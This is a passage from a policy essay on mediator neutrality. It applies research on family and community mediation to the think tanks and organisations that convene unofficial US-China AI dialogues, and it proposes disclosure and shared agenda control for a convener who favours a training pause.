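The partisans in the Jerusalem experiment were all pro-Israeli, and none of the proposals favoured the Palestinians. Pro-Palestinian participants would probably react in the same way, but the experiment included none.

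Both experiments also involved third parties who make proposals, which a facilitator does not do. But a facilitator's documents can work like proposals, such as an agenda that lists the seven-year schedule first or a draft summary that says it has "broad interest". If people judge these documents as they judged the proposals in the experiments, they will ask who wrote them and whether they help their own side.

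### What parties in real mediations notice

A study of actual disputes had more encouraging results. In *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019) surveyed the parties and mediators from 35 sessions at community mediation centres. They asked whether the mediator treated the parties equally (symmetry) and explained what she had done or was about to do (transparency).

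The parties overwhelmingly thought their mediators had acted neutrally. Parties who reported more symmetry or more transparency also tended to rate the mediator as more neutral, and symmetry appeared to matter more. Symmetry was also associated with satisfaction with the process, but transparency was not.

Neither speaking order nor talking time correlated significantly with how equally the parties thought they were treated. Parties may care less about talking time than about whether the mediator seems interested in them. Or they may fail to notice an advantage that Cobb and Rifkin would see in a transcript. The sample is also small. If each of the 35 sessions counts as one observation, a correlation has to be above about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

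Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard acknowledge that their sample may have a selection bias, since people who felt badly treated may have been less willing to take part. Someone who says "she treated us equally" is also likely to say "she was neutral", because the two mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. And if Greatbatch and Dingwall are right about people's accounts of meetings, a survey cannot show whether the mediators actually steered the discussion. Paul never accused his mediator of bias in the thirteen minutes they analysed, even though she kept bringing the discussion back to a house he did not want to live in.

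Mediators and parties may also judge neutrality by different standards, so a mediator can meet her own standard without meeting her clients'. Cheevers compared client evaluations from Ireland's Family Mediation Service with a survey of Irish mediators and found that both groups considered neutrality important but emphasised different aspects of it.

The result on transparency does not show whether a facilitator should reveal her opinions, because explaining why she wants to see each delegation separately is different from telling them she prefers a seven-year schedule. It also differs from the UN mediator's duty to disclose the norms that guide her. A study of disclosure would have to compare mediators who stated their views with mediators who held similar views but kept quiet.

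### Declaring a view or restraining it

Some people conclude from evidence like this that neutrality is a fiction and that third parties should say what they think. According to Cheevers, the mediation scholar Bernard Mayer considers it naive to expect a mediator's values and knowledge not to influence the process. Smith (1985), in *Effectiveness of the Biased Mediator*, argues that international mediators should clearly acknowledge their vital interests and explain what these imply. Smith thinks biased mediators can be effective if they have significant interests in the welfare of both parties and some power over each.

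Greatbatch and Dingwall come close to this position. They see nothing wrong in principle with a mediator pressing for a particular kind of settlement. They object when the parties cannot recognise the pressure and choose whether to go along with it, or when the goal is her personal choice and she is accountable to no one for it. If Paul's mediator had said at the start that she thought young children should stay in the family home, he could have argued with her, or at least understood why she kept asking about the tenants.

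But declaring a view does not stop a facilitator from steering the talks, and it has drawbacks. Once the hydrologist tells the delegations that she favours seven years, the upstream side may suspect a trap even in a suggestion that would help it, as participants did with the Trojan horse mediator. The downstream side might accept unwelcome suggestions from her more easily. Whether declaring a view is worthwhile depends on what the parties already know. The hydrologist's article on the river is already in print, so she loses little by mentioning it. But if a facilitator develops a preference during the talks and announces it, the delegations may start bargaining with her instead of each other.

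The other response treats neutrality as a discipline. Stulberg argues that justice requires mediators to be neutral and that they can achieve this in practice. In the Civil Rights Mediation Oral History Project's *How would you describe your work in terms of your neutrality*, the American mediator Bob Hughes says that he had strong feelings about right and wrong in his cases and would "just sit there and bite my tongue". He told the parties that if he seemed to favour one side, that side would have an extra member and nobody would be mediating.

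Duffy's *Empathy, Neutrality and Emotional Intelligence* describes two reactions that a mediator has to restrain. The first is countertransference, a term from therapy for reactions to a client that come from the therapist's own unresolved experiences. For example, a mediator who went through a bitter divorce may identify with a husband who has lost his home. The second is emotional contagion, in which people unconsciously copy each other's expressions and posture and begin to feel the same way. Mediators who care about their clients are especially vulnerable, according to Duffy, but a mediator who holds back too much may leave a party feeling that nobody understands them. Duffy thinks the mediator's reactions may be unavoidable, but that a mediator with enough self-awareness can notice them and keep them from affecting her behaviour.

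Hughes's method would prevent a mediator from stating her opinion, but not from letting it influence her next question. Paul's mediator mostly kept her opinions to herself. Self-awareness may not be enough either, since the mediators in Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard's study rated their own neutrality even higher than the parties did.

Discipline is more convincing when someone else can check it. Greatbatch and Dingwall decided that the mediator had steered partly because she had not systematically explored each party's preferred solution in turn. A colleague could apply the same test during a meeting. At the river talks, he could record how long the group spends on each schedule and how many follow-up questions the facilitator asks about it, then show her the figures at lunch. If she has asked two questions about the three-year schedule and eleven about the seven-year schedule, she can correct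 this in the afternoon, whatever she thinks of the reservoir.

None of these studies compared facilitators with and without such checks, so it is unknown how much bias the checks would remove. But the transcripts are evidence against calling neutrality a fiction. Paul's mediator could have kept her preference and still given him a fairer hearing by spending five of the thirteen minutes asking what the houses would sell for.

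### From family disputes to rival states

Experts from rival states should be harder to steer than Paul and Hazel. They have usually sat through many meetings, come with colleagues who can object, and can ask to return to a subject the next day. They also have less reason to give in, because participants in unofficial talks do not have to settle anything.

The advantage of speaking first may also be smaller in unofficial talks, because delegations often bring prepared papers and the second speaker can present more than a denial. If the background paper for the meeting defines the problem before anyone speaks, the facilitator or convener might have the advantage instead.

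The written summary is a closer parallel. Paul's mediator offered to write one when Hazel had accepted the support plan but Paul had not clearly done so. In unofficial talks, a summary may be the only account of the meeting that officials at home see. A facilitator who writes three pages on one schedule and a paragraph on the other influences officials who were not there and cannot correct her. Delegates can protect themselves by reading the draft before it goes out, if she gives them time to compare it with their own notes.

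The experiments probably apply best when the parties don't yet know the third party. Arad and Carnevale's participants had real sympathies in a real conflict, so they were more like delegates than people arguing over an invented dispute would be. But they were judging a label and a proposal. A delegate who has known a facilitator for five years has better evidence and may stop caring about the label. However, delegates also have to explain themselves to suspicious colleagues at home, who know only the facilitator's nationality and publications.

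Talks between states also involve differences of language and culture. *Culture in the mediation of international disputes* argues that a mediator's closeness to one side can improve her access, her influence and the prospects for agreement. That closeness could also make selective facilitation more likely. A facilitator who speaks one delegation's language well will catch its hints and jokes and ask about them, but she may not follow up on an equally important remark from the other delegation because the interpreter made it sound dull.

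Experienced delegates may be less likely than small claimants to complain. A small claimant can accuse the mediator of bias and go back to court, but a senior official who thinks a facilitator is steering the talks may thank her, advise his ministry to ignore the summary, and send a junior colleague next time.

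## Which standard conveners of AI talks between rival states must meet

By late 2026, American and Chinese experts were meeting regularly outside official channels to talk about AI. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. The best-documented conveners have all published opinions on AI, the rivalry between the two countries, or both, so all of them would be open to doubt under Stulberg's version of neutrality.

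The US and Chinese governments also held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no others for two years. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again. After Xi visited the United States that September, the Chinese foreign ministry announced an official AI dialogue, with a round planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). In mid-November MacCarthy expected the round to go ahead before the two presidents met in Shenzhen (*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, 2026). An idea from a private meeting could now reach an official one within weeks, so it mattered more who had chosen the topics.

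### A view on the rivalry and a view on the risk

A convener of these talks can have views on two matters of substance, the rivalry between the states and the risk from AI. The rivalry raises questions such as whether the United States should sell China advanced chips, whether Chinese companies have copied American models, and which country should slow down. Views on the risk concern how dangerous AI is and how much weight to give to loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop.

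A convener's view on the rivalry is like the hydrologist's opinion on the filling schedule in the river dispute, because both favour one side. A view on the risk is more like an engineer's worry that the dam could burst, which would be bad for both states. But the obvious precaution with a weak dam is to fill it slowly, which helps the downstream state whether or not the engineer intends it. Similarly, a convener who is very worried about loss of control will tend to want slower development, which affects the leading country differently from the one behind.

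The same person often expresses both kinds of view. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A reader in Beijing could easily see the proposed slowdown as a way to keep China behind. Four days earlier, three US government agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless.

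Scott Singer, who convenes Track Two talks on AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also openly holds some views that favor one side and others that people on both sides share. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) takes an American position by rejecting any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He also wants both governments to treat the most extreme risks as real and shared, and many Chinese scientists would agree with him.

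### Why an agenda is already a position

The two sides rank the dangers differently. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that the American side tends to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, and the Chinese side on the stability of its political system and on making its own hardware. Experts told NPR that this difference also affects the unofficial talks. The vocabulary differs too. Participants in one dialogue noted that the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, does not match what Americans mean by "AI security".

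The official talks of 2024 went badly partly because nobody had settled their subject. According to Singer, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans said afterwards they had raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026).

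A convener who schedules five sessions on loss of control and none on chips has adopted the American ranking of the issues, even if she chairs all five perfectly. Leaving chips out because they are too political also suits the United States, which has the best ones. Kimmel argues that the governments already discuss export controls in economic talks and should keep them there. That may well be sensible, but a Chinese delegation could see it as a ruling against its main concern. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead lists chip controls among the issues the official dialogue must address, along with open-source models and China's access to American models.

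A convener cannot set an impartial agenda by merging the two governments' public lists of priorities, because the result would be mostly American. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the official dialogue, so American proposals shape much of the discussion.

The difference in how rival states rank AI risks may be shrinking. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Xi has said that AI must always stay under human control. But states that agree a danger exists can still disagree about how much of a three-day meeting to spend on it.

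### Who convenes the talks

Since October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the aim as finding out how each side decides to use AI in national security and whether they could agree on limits. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries.

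Neither institute is detached from the rivalry. A former US under secretary of defense has led the American delegation (Brookings, 2025), and the commentary on laying the groundwork advises Washington to build support among allies for its own vision of the rules. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes that Washington needs to change its mindset and stop treating China only as a rival. David Edelman, an American participant, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

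The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is an American non-profit that has been involved in exchanges since at least 1972, when it co-hosted the Chinese table tennis team's visit to the United States. It is open about its tie to the United States, saying that frank dialogue with Chinese leaders creates chances to "promote U.S. interests". It also works with Chinese partners, and in October 2025 it held its eighth dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund in Beijing.

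The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out the joint advice that meeting produced for both governments. The participants wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, and each country to promise not to launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. They also proposed replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses that do not affect national security. This last proposal takes a position on the rivalry, and some delegates came from industries that could gain from it. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association, and the American one included a senior vice president of a technology trade association. Whoever invited these delegates brought their industries' interests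 into the talks.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the Geneva mediator whose staff Dziatkowiec interviewed, has no such national role. Over two years, it convened American and Chinese experts, and a third delegation from Europe and Latin America, to draft a code of conduct for military systems that use AI. The participants were academics and former officials, including some with backgrounds in intelligence and weapons design. The Centre wanted to get away from public positions and see whether experts could agree on limits before such systems became too common to restrict.

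This aim takes no side between Washington and Beijing, but it reflects a view of the risk. Someone who thought that AI would make weapons more accurate and wars less bloody might see no hurry to limit such weapons. The Centre also has a working relationship with one of the Chinese institutes. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the two co-hosted four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025.

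Of the four, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most openly committed to a position on AI risk. They bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, which runs them, states its mission as driving "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and sharing the benefits of AI. It started as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Its funders include the Packard Foundation, which is American. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

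IDAIS also publishes statements that urge governments to act, so it is an advocate as well as a convener. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, have drawn on these statements when making policy. Zhang supports the dialogue, but if he is right, its choice of topics has already had some effect on policy.

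These conveners overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Xiao Qian of CISS was in the Chinese delegation to the National Committee's dialogue, CISS co-hosted talks with the Geneva mediator, and Tsinghua professors have signed IDAIS statements. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Tsinghua also sent people to two private meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere in Geneva in 2023. The Berggruen Institute helped fund the Brookings dialogue and was a partner in the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Its magazine, Noema, had already taken the position in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that a code of conduct for military AI would be in both powers' interest. If the conveners of four dialogues all report that Chinese experts take loss of control seriously, they may partly be reporting the opinions of the same few people.

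### How the four positions judge them

The table applies the four positions on neutrality and partiality to each convener.

| Convener | Neutrality | Even-handedness with open commitments | Insider-partial | Biased mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Fails on the rivalry | Passes if the two share control | Best fit | Each could persuade its own government |
| National Committee | Fails on the rivalry | Passes with an equal Chinese partner | Fits on the American side | Could persuade Washington |
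| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Passes on the rivalry, doubtful on the risk | Good fit | Poor fit, as an outsider | Little to offer |
| IDAIS | Passes on the rivalry, fails on the risk | Passes if others help set the agenda | Fits among scientists, not officials | Little to offer |

Stulberg objected to a public commitment to a particular outcome. He might therefore accept the Geneva mediator, who wanted limits of some kind but not a particular text. IDAIS is harder to defend on Stulberg's terms, because it has called for specific measures and can hardly be indifferent when delegates discuss them.

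The United Nations' approach seems more favorable to both IDAIS and a Geneva foundation, because their commitments, like the UN's rule on amnesties, apply to both sides. But a UN mediator can cite a mandate from member states, and nobody has given either organization a mandate to reduce AI risk. They depend entirely on the delegates' consent, so they have good reason to ask for it explicitly.

In this field, Brookings and CISS most closely resemble Shogreen and Parajón, the Nicaraguan churchmen who each had the trust of one side. Each institute can speak frankly to its own government and has to face the consequences at home. Hass says the dialogue's progress over seven years has been uneven, with some meetings that seemed to make no progress and others that achieved a lot. Two institutes without that history could easily have given up after a bad meeting.

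Touval and Zartman's argument for biased mediators does not apply to any of the four, because none can withhold money, chips or weapons from either government. Kydd's argument may apply to the two with national ties. Washington is more likely to believe an American think tank that says a Chinese concern is genuine if the think tank has always supported a US technological lead.

### Hosting, agenda, chairing and messages

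A convener does several jobs, and a view that would be harmless in one can be a serious problem in another.

A host finds the money and the venue and sends the invitations. Xiao wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree without risking their future travel or their institutions. A host's opinion about loss of control of AI has little effect on whether the venue is discreet. Its funding and ties matter more, because one side may not want to meet on the other's territory or at its expense. The host should tell both sides who is paying, and follow the UN's rule of refusing money whose conditions would affect the process.

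Conveners need to take more care over invitations than over hotels, as the mismatched delegations of 2024 showed. Paired institutes can each choose their own team, so neither controls who speaks for the other side. However, the Chinese institute may need official approval to take part. Kyle Chan of Brookings said of the official talks that a "green light from the top" in Beijing makes a difference, and Scott Kennedy, who takes part in another dialogue, told NPR that unofficial talks also need some government support. The Chinese institute is therefore useful partly because of its tie to the government.

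Nobody can choose the agenda neutrally, so the best available standard is for the partners to control it jointly. Each side could list five topics, and the partners could take two from each list and agree on a fifth. This would probably put both chips and loss of control of AI on the agenda, and neither side would have to pretend that the other's topic was a shared priority. A convener with a strong view on the risk can take part as long as it cannot overrule the partners.

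It can be hard to see where a list of topics came from. Kimmel asked experts to rate twelve possible topics for the official dialogue, some of them taken from a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. The paper's lead author is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS (see *Saad Siddiqui*). This isn't improper, and the paper's list may be the best available. But if a committed convener's researchers leave out a topic, it may never be rated, let alone given a session.

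Chairs must be even-handed, and the Dartmouth Conference's practice of having one chair from each side suits this requirement well. Without a second chair, even a clever exercise can skew a discussion towards one side. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial dialogue on military AI that used scenarios about invented countries. In one scenario, a weapon killed a pilot from the other country, and the exercise was partly meant to prove that an algorithm was to blame and nobody had intended the death. The participants soon realised that no one would believe such a claim in a crisis.

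A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the scenario was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss broad principles and now saw the need for detail. The official was proud of having convinced them. The lesson was probably useful, but the scenario also supported the Americans' preference for detailed discussion. A Chinese co-chair could have written the next scenario, perhaps about a state that agrees to detailed testing rules and finds that it has revealed too much about its weapons.

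The glossary that Brookings and CISS produced is a better model for handling a disagreement. At a meeting in Munich, the two teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their governments had published rather than negotiating a common definition of each term. A chair can lead this kind of comparison whatever her own views on autonomous weapons are.

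Carrying messages is the one job for which bias can be an advantage. The former official said that people like him can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues in government. Sarah Beran, a former US official who is about to lead the National Committee, told NPR that after China cut off military talks in 2022, the Biden administration used Track Two meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then took the results back to official channels and negotiated there. Someone the White House already trusted could do this much more easily than a detached foreigner.

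The same ties give the other side a reason to be careful. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argued for official talks because they let Americans see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and that she spoke of how to exploit those vulnerabilities. The official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report from Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing sooner. Delegates already carry messages in both directions, so the convener has little reason to carry any herself. If she does, she should pass on what people have asked her to and leave out her own estimate of how willing they are.

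### A convener who wants any deal

That restraint matters most for a convener who favours neither country but badly wants a safety agreement. She resembles Kydd's mediator who wants only peace and therefore says whatever will prevent a war. The comparison suggests that she has a motive to overstate how dangerous AI is and how ready the other side is to make a deal. This is an inference from Kydd's model, not a finding about any of the four conveners.

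The second is more worrying because it is harder to check. Both countries have scientists who can test a claim about danger. Singer cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had given results similar to Anthropic's. But American officials have no way to test whether Beijing would accept inspectors. If a convener tells them that senior people in Beijing are "closer than you think", they can only ask themselves why she is saying so.

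The problem depends on how the convener feels about a bad deal. Suppose the US and China are considering a pause in training new models. For Washington, a pause that both sides keep is worth 1, no deal is worth 0, and a pause that China secretly breaks is worth −3. Washington should then want a pause only if the chance that China keeps it is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3).

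Now suppose the convener thinks there is a 60% chance that China is reliable. If she minds a broken pause as much as Washington does, she will advise against the deal. If she would lose only 1 from a broken pause, she expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and will vouch for China, although Washington would expect to lose 0.6. If she counts any signature as a success, she will vouch for China even if she thinks it will probably cheat. An American official who knows this cannot learn much from her assurance. The same calculation applies in Beijing, where officials would worry about American cheating.

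People who are sincerely worried about AI may be more trustworthy than this suggests. If one side secretly broke a pause, the result could be less safe than having no pause, because the honest side would fall behind and everyone would relax. A convener who understands this has what Kydd called exploitation aversion, and would prefer no deal to one that a government will cheat on. A convener is more worrying if her funders judge her by the number of joint statements, or if she has told so many people that a deal is close that failure would embarrass her. She would be easier to trust if she had once published a report saying that the sides were further apart than she had hoped.

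A poll by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, fits the inference. It covered seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial dialogues. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two of the twelve topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

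This does not show that anyone exaggerates. Optimists may be more likely to join unofficial talks, and former officials may be gloomy after years of failed ones. Participants in unofficial talks may also know more about Chinese scientists' recent thinking. All thirteen people came through Kimmel's contacts or their referrals. Because the same people rated every topic, the agreement across topics is much weaker evidence than twelve separate polls would be. Still, an official who hears about China's readiness only from participants in unofficial talks should expect a rosier picture than former negotiators would give.

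### Putting a pause on the agenda

In a hypothetical case, the convener is a small group based in neither the United States nor China. Its staff believe both countries should stop training more powerful models for a year, with inspections to verify that they have. They are planning a three-day meeting for eight Americans and eight Chinese, and they want the pause on the agenda.

Slowing AI development was a mainstream topic in the United States by September 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei's call to pace development, though Trump had rejected the idea. NPR reported that the American companies' push for a global agreement was poorly received in China.

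A pause that applied equally to both states would affect them differently. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. China Daily cites an estimate from October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year. A country catching up this fast gives up more by stopping than the leader does. An American sceptic worries instead that American companies would stop while Chinese training continued where inspectors could not go.

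The convener should disclose its view before it invites anyone. It should tell both delegations by letter that it favours a pause, for how long and on what terms. It should also name its funders, say whether any grant mentions a pause, and list any links to AI companies, particularly those whose leaders have called for a slowdown. A Chinese scientist may decide not to come after reading this, but that is better than her learning it from a newspaper after she has attended.

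The convener should share control of the agenda with an American partner and a Chinese partner, each of whom should be able to reword, add or strike out items. For example, either partner could replace "How should the two countries verify a pause?", which assumes that they should have one, with "Under what conditions, if any, would either government consider a pause?" The Chinese partner might add the question of whether American chip controls would stay in force during a pause. If the convener ruled that off-topic, it would be taking a position on the rivalry as well as the risk.

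The background papers also need to be impartial. One paper could argue for a pause, and someone who thinks a pause is a mistake could write another of equal length. Discussion of the pause might take up one of six sessions.

The convener should hand over the chair for the session on a proposed pause to a pair, one from each country, or to someone with no published position on a pause. One of the convener's staff could then argue openly for the proposal, with the same speaking time as anyone else. Two note-takers, one from each delegation, should write the summary and give objections as much space as support. The delegates should brief their own governments, so that officials in Washington don't hear from the convener that Beijing is ready to accept a pause.

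The convener could keep its role as host and pay for technical work that both partners have approved, such as a study of whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is doing. It may have to accept a smaller result than it wanted. James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, which would not commit either side to any restraint.

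If one partner strikes the pause from the agenda, the convener can go ahead without it or hold a separate meeting with "pause" in the title. A separate meeting would be an honest way to develop the idea. But most of the people who accepted would already be interested in a pause, so a joint statement from them would be very little evidence of what their countries would accept.

### Objections to requiring neutrality, and to dropping it

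A rule requiring neutrality on the risk would exclude many of the people most likely to organise these talks. Edelman points out that serving officials do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so the work falls to others. Those who want to do it are usually worried about AI, and so are many of the foundations that pay them. The rule would also exclude IDAIS, whose opinions anyone can read and allow for, but admit a convener who had strong opinions and had never published them.

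Defenders of committed conveners can also point to the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that only years of quiet dialogue had made this possible. But the Brookings article on urgent AI risks argues that the leaders negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each country already wanted the restraint for its own reasons. Shanahan was closer to the talks, but he also has more reason to think they mattered. The agreement is therefore fair evidence that partisan conveners do no harm, and weaker evidence that they help.

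The old argument from weakness, however, applies fully to these conveners, who have nothing but trust to work with. Suspicion of AI safety is already high in China, where state media have accused the United States of confusing it with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel. If one convener were found to have used a safety meeting to campaign for a pause, Chinese institutions might stop accepting invitations from the others. Cormick and Patton had the same fear about environmental mediators who seemed beholden to one interest.

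Much of the harm would also fall unfairly on the participants. Xiao describes researchers who worry that taking part in good-faith technical discussions could make travel harder or cause political trouble for their institutions. A convener that misjudges how much advocacy a meeting can bear may lose a grant, while a Chinese participant might lose her passport and an American participant a security clearance. Disclosure protects participants only if they learn of the convener's view early enough to decline the invitation and the convener then keeps to what it disclosed.

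Finally, if every convener thinks that loss of control is urgent, nobody will test whether it is. The conveners may never invite an economist in Shanghai who thinks unemployment is the greater danger, or an engineer in California who finds loss of control far-fetched. Joint control of the agenda does not help if both partners entered the field because of the same worry. At least one dialogue could have a convener with no settled opinion on how dangerous AI is, and officials could compare that dialogue's reports with the others.
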